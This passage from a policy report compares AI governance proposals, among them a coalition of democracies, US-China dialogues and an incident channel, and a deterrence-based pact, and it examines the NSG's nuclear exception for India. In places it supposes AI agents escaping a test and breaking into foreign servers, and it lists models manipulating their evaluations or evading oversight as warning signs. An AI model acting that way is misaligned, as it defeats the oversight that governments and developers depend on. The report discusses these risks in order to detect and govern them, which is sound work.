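Whether that justifies an attack depends on probabilities that governments will dispute. Suppose a government sees a 10% chance that a foreign project will end in human extinction, and a 20% chance that bombing it will start a nuclear war. Even if the bombing were certain to stop the project, the government would have to consider extinction more than twice as bad as nuclear war for the attack to make sense. Someone who thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone will readily accept the risk of nuclear war. The state being attacked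 probably thinks the danger is much smaller, or it would not have started the project.

Clear rules may deter a state that fears losing its data centres, but they are much less convincing when the state can threaten to destroy cities in return. Members would in practice depend on trade restrictions, sanctions and sabotage against a nuclear-armed outsider, and even sabotage could escalate. The draft therefore depends on most nuclear-armed states joining willingly, which gives them the bargaining power that a policy of no special terms is supposed to deny them.

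### The coalition proposed at the G7

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, dated 11 June 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, spread AI's economic benefits and defend each other against hostile uses of AI. Amodei argues that joining the coalition should become steadily more attractive, and staying outside less so.

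Six days later Amodei took the idea to a closed lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for the United States to lead a coalition on AI rules and standards. According to an anonymous source quoted in *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (PYMNTS, 2026), Amodei said cooperation should include trade in chips and critical components, and "structured access" to frontier models, which usually means using a model under controls without receiving its weights. The same source said the cooperation should exclude China. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead on standards, but the lunch produced no binding commitments.

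OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called for an international forum with globally accepted testing standards. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, spoke of a US-led forum for democratic countries. In Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026), Lehane described standards as a pathway to "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models". A strict club needs to offer this bargain, giving members access in return for accepting the rules.

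Amodei's essay gives both reasons for exclusion. He would welcome countries that are not natural allies if they met the coalition's standards, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. If it does not, he wants democracies to be in the best position to "contain and outcompete" repressive regimes. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines, so he has a strong reason to value the lead for its own sake.

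The conditions also go well beyond safety. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. There is a good case for this because a government could use the same chips to train a safe model and to monitor its citizens. But a club that demands political reform will probably lose some states that would have accepted testing and inspection. China would have to cooperate on defence with its main rival and change how it governs, but the reported version of the plan excludes it anyway.

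| Proposal | What India would have to do | What China would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulate the largest training runs, track its chips and satisfy the agency | The same, if the agency let it take part |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute draft | Accept the training ban and monitoring, without a guaranteed council seat | Accept the same limits as a founder with a veto |
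| Amodei's coalition | Meet standards on safety, civil liberties and protection of technology | Meet those standards too, which would require political change |

Defenders of the coalition can answer that China is unlikely to accept any serious safety rule soon, so members lose little by leaving it out and gain time by staying ahead. That may be right, but it is an argument for containing China, and members who accept it should not expect containment to also persuade China to join.

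The coalition also has a problem with its own members. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts that Washington's June order barring foreigners from Anthropic's newest models came a day after Amodei's essay appeared. The order also applied to citizens of allied countries. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that Anthropic had to suspend the models for every customer. Andrea Renda, a researcher at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset".

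Denying access to outsiders gives states a reason to join only if members can rely on having access themselves. In the earlier example, membership was worth $10 billion a year and cost $6 billion. If a state sees an even chance that Washington will cut it off after it joins, the expected benefit falls to $5 billion, less than the cost. Carney responded to the order by saying Canada needed to "build out and diversify". President Macron used the summit to explore access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). A strict coalition would need a binding promise from the United States to maintain members' access before it could ask much of anyone else.

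### Dangers that cross the coalition's border

Four days before the G7 lunch, Jordan Ryan criticised Amodei's essay in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), written for the Toda Peace Institute. Ryan agrees that governments should be able to block dangerous models but objects to a closed group of states. A pathogen designed with an AI's help would spread beyond the coalition's borders, and so would an AI that escaped human control. Inspectors need to see the places where the danger is, which may be in countries the coalition does not trust. Ryan adds that states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write.

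A supporter of strict exclusion can reply that if a dangerous model anywhere threatens everyone, members have even more reason to keep advanced chips away from developers they cannot inspect. This argument works for a country that could not build such a model without imported chips, but it is much weaker for China, which already builds frontier systems and would keep doing so without outside inspection.

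Ryan points out that governments designed the NPT and IAEA safeguards for rivals as well as friends, but this precedent also partly supports a strict club, because the treaty offered India no special terms. An agreement can therefore include rivals and still refuse to make exceptions, provided that rivals can join on terms they had some part in writing. Ryan's objection is much stronger against a coalition that wants to keep a rival behind, because its members would give up inspections in the country where they may need them most.

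Ryan would start with a UN General Assembly process on verification and give the states most exposed to cyber and biological risks a central role in setting standards. A body broader than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. The difficulty is that this would take time. Ryan recalls that governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, and the United States then rejected the draft in 2001. He takes this as a reason to begin early. A coalition could begin sooner with its own companies and invite rivals into the work on verification without first agreeing to sell them chips.

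## The case for agreeing with the rival power first

Another approach is for the United States and China to agree first on a small commitment that binds both equally, such as a duty to warn each other about dangerous incidents. Other states would join later, and the commitments would grow. Both powers would then help write the safety rules from the start, whereas a coalition that invites its rivals to help with verification has still written its rules without them.

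When friendly states agree on rules among themselves first, they leave their hardest problems until last. The rival suspects that the finished rules were aimed at it, and companies at home fear being overtaken.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began roughly this way, with talks that included both the United States and the Soviet Union. But the two rivals were mainly agreeing to keep nuclear weapons from other countries. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to restrain their own companies, which is much harder.

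Scher and colleagues also start with the United States and China, but they ask both to give up the most powerful AI. A first deal on warnings would require far less, and neither side would have to supply chips or models to the other.

### China's objection to exclusive groups

In October 2023, President Xi Jinping announced the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative says that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to obstruct other countries' AI development, both of which Amodei's coalition of democracies would do.

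Xi made a similar point to President Trump at the White House on 24 September 2026. According to the official Chinese account of the talks, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), he called both countries major AI powers that compete but have more to gain from cooperating. He said each should develop its own strengths instead of putting up defences against the other. He wanted the two governments to keep talking about AI's risks and benefits, work together to prevent its misuse, and keep the technology under human control.

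The two leaders also agreed that day to base their relationship on "respect, fairness and reciprocity". In Xinhuanet's *元首外交引领书写中美关系时代新篇* (2026), Da Wei, who directs a security research centre at Tsinghua University, explained respect as accepting each other's political system and core interests, fairness as neither side pursuing an absolute advantage, and reciprocity as dealing with each other's concerns as equals. Da was describing the whole relationship, but the same principles would rule out an AI agreement designed to preserve an American lead.

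This position also suits China's interests, since a country that needs foreign chips gains from a principle against withholding technology. China has also kept India out of an exclusive group, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Still, the position is consistent with China's demand for common membership criteria in that group, and it suggests that China would accept an equal exchange with the United States more readily than an invitation to join a group that others founded.

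### From Beijing to Washington

Trump visited Beijing for a summit with Xi from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University (2026) credited the summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, written by American and other specialists, was more cautious and described the promise of the new channels for dialogue as uncertain. In July, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said that China was willing to work with the United States to carry out what the leaders had agreed on AI (The Beijing News, *外交部：愿在人工智能领域落实好中美元首重要共识*, 2026).

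Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September to discuss trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Stan (2026) writes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

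Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and his visit produced two agreements on AI:

- **A dialogue:** The US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue would let the two governments "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange by November.
- **An incident channel:** The two governments would set up a direct line for AI incidents.

Both governments announced the channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to speed up separate work on communication between their armed forces in a crisis.

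The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. The Chinese press kept the older term, and Caixin's headline, *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026), refers to a channel for "artificial intelligence incidents". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people. The Trump administration seems to mean AI in general, but if it ever adopted the researchers' narrower meaning, the channel would not cover failures of ordinary models.

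American officials also set limits on the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Trump said at the time of the summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

### Bessent's agenda and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that he expected the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". He said they had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He wanted to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, but warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide (The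 Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Bessent said the next Trump–Xi meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, would advance the dialogue. According to Xinhua's official English account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The leaders agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. 杨 and 王 (2026) also report in the longer Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, that Trump named superintelligence as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy.

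Neither account mentions the dialogue, the incident channel or guardrails. The White House's *President Trump Talks China, Iran, Super Intelligence, and the Path Ahead* (2026) promoted an interview Trump gave to Fox News from Shenzhen.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from press coverage. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish them, and that Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator, so its report is weak evidence of an agreement that the Chinese accounts don't mention. Trump may have been describing the channel or a general intention.

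It is also unclear whether the dialogue's exchange due by November took place. The leaders' conversation may have been the exchange, or officials may have met separately without announcing it. Neither government has published any result.

| Subject | What the governments have said | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Agreed in September, with an exchange due by November | Whether that exchange took place, and who takes part |
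| Incident channel | Both agreed to establish it | When it will operate, and what each side must report |
| Testing before release | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices | Whether either country will require tests |
| Human control | Xi and Bessent both support it | What developers would have to do |
| "Minimum guardrails" | The official Chinese accounts do not mention them | What they are, and whether both sides agreed to them |

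### What happens after an alert

A channel without agreed procedures may fail when the two governments need it. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

Suppose an American company's AI agents escape from a test and break into servers in China. The company may not notice the escape for several hours, and it may want to investigate before telling anyone. American officials then have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report to China. If they do report it, Chinese officials have to decide whether it was an accident or an attack.

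A working agreement would need at least the following:

- a threshold for reporting, such as any AI system that gains unauthorised access to computers in the other country
- an office in each capital with technical staff on duty at all hours
- a deadline for the first warning, even if the facts are incomplete
- duties after the warning, such as stopping the system, keeping its records and answering questions
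- a promise not to exploit weaknesses that the warning reveals.

The last item is the most difficult because a government that reports a dangerous flaw in one of its models also reveals the flaw to its rival. It will be tempted to wait until the company has fixed the problem, when the warning may be useless. Each government could begin by reporting incidents that have already spread to the other country, which will probably discover them anyway.

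### Wagman's pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard Kennedy School fellow who used to chair the Financial Action Task Force's risk group, thinks the two governments could go beyond warnings. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026), she argues that they could agree to slow dangerous development without trusting each other or sharing political values.

Wagman starts from the premise that neither country will hold back if it expects the other to keep going. She does not expect the two to agree soon on privacy, censorship or military use. But neither benefits from losing control of a system that can copy itself, evade oversight or help someone carry out a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, so she would confine the pact to those dangers.

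She also opposes a permanent speed limit on AI. The governments would agree in advance on warning signs:

- AI systems do a rapidly growing share of AI research on their own.
- Models make more sophisticated attempts to manipulate their evaluations.
- Models move sharply towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities.
- A developer's use of computing power rises unusually fast.
- Developers adopt methods that make it much harder for people to see what increasingly autonomous systems are doing.

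If these signs showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, developers would slow or pause specified work before reaching it. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants each side to have a good enough chance of catching the other cheating, and the consequences to be serious enough, that both prefer to comply.

The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on how much a country could gain by it. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 points to each country, an open race is worth 1, and racing secretly while the other holds back is worth 4. If getting caught leads to an open race, a cheating country's expected score is 4 minus 3 times the chance of detection. Complying is better once that chance exceeds one in three. An extra one-point penalty for getting caught lowers the threshold to one in four.

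Suppose a successful secret race is worth 10 points because the winner expects to dominate the other country. Without the extra penalty, the chance of detection would then have to exceed 78%. Wagman's pact would therefore need very good inspection if, as Amodei believes, a three-year lead in AI could be militarily decisive. Much weaker inspection would be acceptable if the loser would catch up, or if an uncontrolled system would harm the winner too.

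The warning signs are also hard to see. Outsiders may notice a large new data centre, but mostly only the company knows how much of its research AI is doing. Wagman notes that Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, but argues that this helps within a company without reassuring a rival government.

The two countries would also probably reach the warning signs at different times. If only the leading country has to slow down, its rival can catch up. If both have to slow down, the country behind will suspect that the pact is meant to keep it behind, which China's idea of fairness rules out. Wagman's reasoning explains why both might want a way to slow down, but negotiators would still have to decide whether warning signs in one country should also stop work in the other.

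### Safety work that rivals could share

Even a government that wants to cooperate may worry about helping its rival build better AI. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked whether cooperation in four areas of research would advance dangerous AI in general, help the rival more than one's own country, reveal other national secrets, or give the rival an opportunity for sabotage.

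Rivals have shared safety technology before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised detonation of nuclear weapons. Both countries benefited from fewer accidents, and American officials could explain the early designs without revealing how the weapons worked.

| Area | Example | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Ways to confirm how much computing power a training run used | Revealing details of chips or data-centre security, or letting a partner hide a flaw in the method |
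| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for protecting model weights | Letting a country shape the standard to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing clusters or research software | Helping a partner develop dangerous systems, or letting it insert a backdoor |
| Evaluations | Joint tests of what a model can do | Revealing methods that improve models, or secrets about cyber weapons |

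Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research and protocols easier for rivals to cooperate on than infrastructure and evaluations. Protocols mostly record what both sides already know. Partners in verification research can often limit themselves to confirming agreed facts, much as the Open Skies Treaty let countries photograph each other's territory only with sensors of a fixed resolution. Publishing the code and paying people to find flaws would make hidden tampering less likely.

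Bessent's agenda includes topics on both sides of this line. Incident alerts are among the safer ones, and a common definition of an incident would fill one of the channel's largest gaps. Testing before release is more delicate. The two governments could safely agree on when developers should test, which dangers they should test for and who should see the results. Sharing the tests themselves is riskier, because a developer can improve its models with the same techniques that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. For example, the instruction to "think step by step" began as a way to get better answers and became part of how some reasoning models work.

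The comparison is limited because Bucknall and colleagues studied the risks of cooperation and left the benefits of each area for later research. Some topics may be safe to share partly because cooperating on them would achieve little. For example, agreeing on a common definition of an incident would reveal almost nothing, but it would not stop anyone from building a dangerous model.

### Weak terms for everyone else

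The United States and China could together set a practical limit on how strict other countries' safety tests can be, even though they cannot legally bind those countries. If a smaller country demanded stricter tests, companies could answer that their models already met the standard of both leading powers. Few countries could get by without any American or Chinese models.

That standard might be low. Trump did not want new guardrails in September, and both governments want freedom for their own developers. The two governments may find it easiest to agree on human control in general terms and on restrictions for countries that do not yet build frontier AI. A future Indian frontier developer could then complain of discrimination, as India did about the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

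A first deal would do less damage if its text called its terms a minimum and left other states free to require more. The text should also explain how other states can join, though Kratsios's warning against "global governance" makes that doubtful. The plan depends on a small bargain growing into a wider agreement, and the US government has said it does not want the dialogue to produce one. China might welcome expansion, but could prefer to carry it out through its own organisation in Shanghai.

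### Talks in place of commitments

Dialogue can also become a substitute for rules. Bucknall and colleagues note that American and Chinese officials held a dedicated AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024 and planned more. That November, the two presidents made a real but narrow commitment, agreeing that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Almost two years later, the main result on AI from Xi's visit to Washington was another dialogue and a channel with no published procedures.

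Defenders of the talks can reply that a hotline is useful even if neither side promises anything else, because a prompt explanation could stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. Analysts told CBS News that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs but created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The meeting in Shenzhen went ahead even though the United States had just tightened its controls on AI chips, so the talks can evidently survive some hostility.

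But they have not yet changed how either country develops AI. The Straits Times reported that Trump and Xi would probably meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A date for opening the channel, a definition of an incident, or a named office in each capital would be better evidence of progress than another statement about human control.

### Where the Paris signatories would fit

The channel is between Washington and Beijing, so the nine governments behind the Paris Declaration have no place in it, but they could still help fill its gaps. Washington and Beijing could both use the evaluation framework planned in Paris without accepting a standard written by the other. A third party's definition of an incident might be easier to adopt for the same reason.

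The nine governments also have an interest in receiving the warnings. If an American company that signed the Declaration had a serious incident, it might want to inform the other signatories while the US government was still deciding what to tell China, and the government could ask it to wait. The nine could avoid that conflict by asking now for a rule that any alert sent through the channel also goes to other affected countries, perhaps with sensitive details removed.

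If the bilateral deal grew into a club, France, Japan and the United Kingdom would be joining on terms that others had written. They would have some leverage, because Japanese and Dutch companies are part of the chip supply chain and the UK has experience in testing frontier models. The Paris governments would have more influence if they agreed on their own conditions before the United States and China finished drafting the deal.

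## Did the exception for India weaken non-proliferation?

Whether an AI safety club should offer any country special terms depends partly on how much the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) weakened the rules against spreading nuclear weapons when it made an exception for India in 2008. If the harm was small, a similar exception for AI looks fairly low-risk. If it was large, members have more reason to insist on common criteria or full membership.

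Critics objected long before the vote. Perkovich (2005), in *Faulty Promises*, pointed out that Washington wanted the world to accept India as a responsible owner of nuclear weapons even though it would not join the NPT. Robert Einhorn of CSIS, a research institute in Washington, testified in 2006 that the deal gave India "virtually all that they wanted", while most of the American gains were speculative. The critics made four predictions:

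- Imported uranium would free India's own uranium for bombs.
- Other states would claim the same treatment.
- Countries that had given up nuclear weapons would feel cheated and resist new duties.
- The United States would lose leverage over Iran and over later buyers of American nuclear technology.

### How imported fuel could help to make bombs

Most Indian power reactors burn natural uranium, as did CIRUS and Dhruva, the two research reactors that made plutonium for India's weapons. Before 2008, Indian mines had to supply both groups. Once imports fuelled the inspected power reactors, the mines could supply the uninspected reactors instead. The weapons programme could therefore gain even if no imported uranium was used in a bomb and inspectors found no violations.

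India could also have made weapons-grade plutonium in the power reactors it kept closed to inspectors. Some of the uranium in a reactor turns into plutonium, which becomes less suitable for weapons the longer the fuel stays in. An operator who wants weapons-grade plutonium therefore removes the fuel early and uses much more of it. Tellis (2006), in *Atoms for War*, assumed that a tonne of fuel yields 6,700 megawatt-days of heat in a reactor run for electricity, but only about 1,000 in one run for weapons-grade plutonium. On his figures, a typical 220-megawatt Indian reactor needs about 30 tonnes of uranium a year for electricity, and would need about 200 to make only weapons-grade plutonium.

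India was short of uranium at the time. According to Rediff, an Indian official told the BBC in July 2005 that "we were desperate" and that India had fuel only until the end of 2006. The government later told parliament that the shortage had reduced electricity generation. India's reactors ran at 61% of capacity in 2009–10 and 79% two years later, as foreign fuel arrived.

Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association warned that India could increase its production from 6–10 bombs a year to several dozen. The most detailed estimate is in the July 2006 draft of *Fissile Materials in South Asia*, by four physicists (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006). They calculated that India could increase its output of weapons-grade plutonium from about seven weapons' worth a year to 40 or 50. The table converts their figures at five kilograms per weapon.

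| Possible source | Plutonium per year | Weapons per year | Connection with the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dhruva | 20–25 kg | 4–5 | None; it was already running |
| Uninspected power reactors | 60–100 kg | 12–20 | Needs domestic uranium, which imports free |
| First large breeder reactor | 130–140 kg | 26–28 | India kept it closed to inspectors |

More than half of the possible increase would come from the breeder, which India was already building and would fuel with plutonium from its own reactors. Imported uranium would contribute little to that share of the increase, though the deal could have brought the breeder under inspection and did not.

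### Tellis's reply on uranium

Tellis argued that uranium did not limit India's arsenal. India's two weapons reactors, CIRUS and Dhruva, together needed 31 to 38 tonnes a year at normal rates of use, while the power reactors running on Indian uranium needed about 478 tonnes. India had roughly 78,000 tonnes in the ground. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of his report, even if India devoted a quarter of the fuel in all eight uninspected power reactors to weapons for the rest of their working lives, those reactors and the two weapons reactors would need at most about 30,000 tonnes. India could then make more than 2,000 additional weapons without importing uranium.

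He blamed the shortage on mines and mills that India had neglected in the 1990s and was now expanding. He also noted that India was separating much less plutonium than its reprocessing plants could handle, and took this as a sign of restraint.

The critics were right that India faced a real shortage, because uranium still in the ground could not fuel reactors right away. But Tellis was right that the shortage would mainly reduce electricity generation. The two weapons reactors used less than a tenth of the uranium India needed, and a government that cared about its deterrent would supply them first. Imports would therefore help the weapons programme substantially only if India also wanted to use its power reactors for weapons.

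Critics also argued that freeing Indian uranium for weapons would breach the NPT's ban on helping other states acquire nuclear weapons. Tellis replied that the treaty requires safeguards only on what a supplier exports. He argued that if freeing a resource counted as help, selling India oil would be illegal too. This is a good legal argument, but it does not settle whether the policy was wise, since the suppliers had chosen in 1992 to go further than the treaty required.

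### What India imported and what it built

The first French deliveries, about 60 tonnes of uranium, arrived in the financial year 2008–09. By 2024–25, India had imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium in various forms, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25*. Over roughly the same period, the electricity India generated each year from imported fuel rose from 3.7 to 39.2 billion kilowatt-hours.

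New suppliers are still appearing. Australia cleared the way for uranium exports to India in July 2026, more than a decade after the two countries signed a nuclear agreement (World Nuclear News, *Australia agrees to export uranium to India*, 2026). Kazakhstan signed another supply contract with India in November (Kemelova, *Kazakhstan Signs New Uranium Supply Contracts With India and China*, 2026).

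The Government of India (2023) has confirmed that it divides fuel as critics expected, with imports supplying the inspected reactors and the state mining company supplying the uninspected ones. This is consistent with a larger weapons programme, but also with the uninspected reactors only generating electricity.

Estimates of India's plutonium and warheads show more clearly what it did. In *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks*, the physicist R. Rajaraman calculated that India had about 648 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in 2008, or 440 if its reactors had run less than reported. Kristensen and Norris (2012), in *New Nuclear Notebook*, estimated that it had 80 to 100 warheads. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) and Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, give later figures.

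| Date | Weapons-grade plutonium | Assembled warheads | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | About 500 kg | Not estimated | Mian and colleagues |
| 2008 | 440–648 kg | Not estimated | Rajaraman |
| 2012 | Not given | 80–100 | Kristensen and Norris |
| 2024 | Enough for up to 210 warheads | About 172 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2025–26 | 560–900 kg | About 190 | Kristensen and Korda |

These figures do not fit a surge in plutonium production. Producing enough plutonium for forty weapons a year would have added more than three tonnes by 2025. Even if Rajaraman's lowest figure and the highest recent one are both correct, the stock grew by less than 30 kilograms a year, not much more than Dhruva could produce alone.

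However, the number of Indian warheads has roughly doubled since 2012. Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists based his latest estimate of 190 largely on the missiles, aircraft and submarines India has to carry them, according to The Week's *How big is India's nuclear arsenal* (2026). India already had enough plutonium for a larger arsenal in 2008, so the growth since then probably depended more on new missiles than on uranium. Pakistan, which received no exception, has about 170 warheads.

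All these estimates are limited because analysts know roughly how much plutonium Dhruva can produce but cannot see what happens in the uninspected power reactors. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) thought that a smaller share of India's weapons plutonium had come from power reactors. India could therefore have made modest use of the freed uranium without being noticed. Claims that India could build some 2,000 warheads, on the other hand, may be too high. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out that they count plutonium still in used fuel, which India has struggled to reprocess.

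The critics could still be right about the size of the arsenal because of the breeder. Mian and colleagues expected India to finish it in 2010, but it reached its first sustained chain reaction only on 6 April 2026, according to South Asian Voices' *Nuclear Issues*. It could produce 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 35 warheads. Pakistan fears that five such reactors would eventually make enough for 175 (South Asian Voices, 2026). India says the breeders are for electricity, but inspectors cannot confirm this.

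### Chinese reactors for Pakistan

Pakistan wanted the same treatment as India from the start. The US government refused because of Pakistan's record of spreading nuclear technology, but China was already building reactors there.

China joined the NSG in 2004. Hibbs and Dalton write that the other members had expected membership to end China's help for Pakistan's nuclear programme. When it joined, China had built one power reactor at Chashma and had agreed to build a second. In October 2008, about six weeks after the exception for India, Pakistan's foreign minister announced that China would build two more, Chashma 3 and 4. They began supplying electricity in 2016 and 2017. China later built two much larger reactors near Karachi, which entered commercial service in 2021 and 2022.

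Pakistan does not accept comprehensive safeguards, so the NSG's guidelines ruled out selling it new reactors. China argued that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan already covered Chashma 3 and 4. NSG members may honour contracts they signed before joining. American officials objected that China had not mentioned these two reactors when it joined. China's argument was even harder to apply to the Karachi reactors, which were of a new design and more than three times as powerful. China mainly stressed that the Karachi trade was peaceful, under IAEA safeguards and consistent with its obligations. It did not ask the NSG for an exception.

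Hibbs and Dalton considered China's reactor sales to Pakistan inconsistent with NSG rules, but noted that inspectors at least have access to the reactors. The sales have probably added little to Pakistan's arsenal, because its weapons plutonium comes from four dedicated reactors at Khushab, according to Kristensen and Korda.

The timing suggests that India's exception encouraged China, but China's legal argument did not depend on India. China cited an agreement made two years before the deal between Bush and Singh, and it had its own reasons to support Pakistan. The exception probably made it harder for other governments to object. The United States had just persuaded every member to set the same rule aside for its own partner, so it was badly placed to lead a campaign against China.

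China's method was also worse for the rule than a formal exception. To get its exception, India had to make public commitments and open more reactors to inspection. Pakistan accepted safeguards on the reactors it bought but made no wider promises to the group.

In 2007 Israel circulated criteria to NSG members that would have let it import nuclear technology too, but the members did not adopt them. The critics were therefore right that other outsiders would want the same terms as India. But the NSG has not made a similar exception for Israel or Pakistan, and Pakistan got reactors because China, an NSG member, was willing to supply them without one.

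### The states that had accepted the full rule

The complaint about fairness goes back to 1995, when the NPT's members had to decide whether to extend the treaty before it expired. According to Hibbs and Dalton, every NSG member pledged to make new nuclear supply conditional on comprehensive safeguards, and the pledge helped win a permanent extension. States without nuclear weapons gave up the chance to threaten the treaty's renewal, partly in return for this pledge, which the suppliers set aside for India in 2008.

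India also got some better terms than states without nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt complained in his Carnegie Endowment article that the United States had given India fuel assurances it had never offered those states. It had also given India general consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, a process that separates out the plutonium.

If resentment over India had seriously damaged the NPT, the damage might show at the treaty's review conferences. Members meet roughly every five years and adopt a final document only if all agree. They last adopted one in 2010, two years after the exception, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). At that conference the suppliers repeated their 1995 pledge, even though they had just made an exception to it.

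The next three conferences failed. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, give these reasons:

- **2015:** The United States rejected a proposal for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction.
- **2022:** Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant.
- **2026:** The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

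Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five recognised nuclear powers for resisting serious talks on disarmament. Flatoff and Kimball do not mention India, even though Kimball was a leading critic of the exception and would have had reason to point out a connection.

Countries without nuclear weapons are frustrated. After the 2026 conference, Ireland, speaking for a group that includes Brazil, Egypt, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, complained that the nuclear-weapon states had shown too little flexibility. Ireland and New Zealand had been among the last to accept India's exception, but their complaint in 2026 was about disarmament.

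The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, has repeatedly called for comprehensive safeguards as a condition of nuclear supply, usually with Israel in mind. India is awkward for the group to criticise because it helped to found the Movement, although only members that have joined the NPT speak for the group at review conferences.

More states accepted stricter inspections after the exception, despite any resentment it caused. The number with an Additional Protocol in force rose from about 90 at the end of 2008 to more than 140 by the mid-2020s. A few important countries still refuse. In December 2008, three months after the exception, Brazil announced that it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament. The timing fits the critics' prediction, but the reason Brazil gave was a grievance that predated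 the exception.

Kimball (2026) concludes in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that governments still express strong support for the treaty but do too little to carry out its commitments. The exception for India may have contributed to that, but it looks like a minor cause compared with stalled disarmament, the dispute over Israel and the attacks on Iran.

### Iran, Saudi Arabia and American leverage

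Henry Sokolski, an early critic of the deal, warned in National Review (2006) that it would make the American case against Iran and North Korea harder to argue. Iranian officials did complain of a double standard. The United States was offering reactors to a country that had built bombs outside the treaty, while demanding that Iran, a member, stop enriching uranium.

Supporters replied that Iran had broken obligations India never accepted, and they could point to India's vote against Iran at the IAEA.

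The exception did not stop other governments from putting pressure on Iran. In June 2010, less than two years after the exception, the UN Security Council adopted its toughest sanctions on Iran yet, with Russia and China voting in favour. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits on its nuclear programme. That agreement began to break down after the United States left it in 2018 for reasons unrelated to India. The sanctions might have come sooner or gone further without the exception, but that would be hard to show.

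Later American nuclear agreements also give the critics limited support. In 2009, months after the exception, the United Arab Emirates promised the United States not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel. These terms were stricter than the United States usually obtained.

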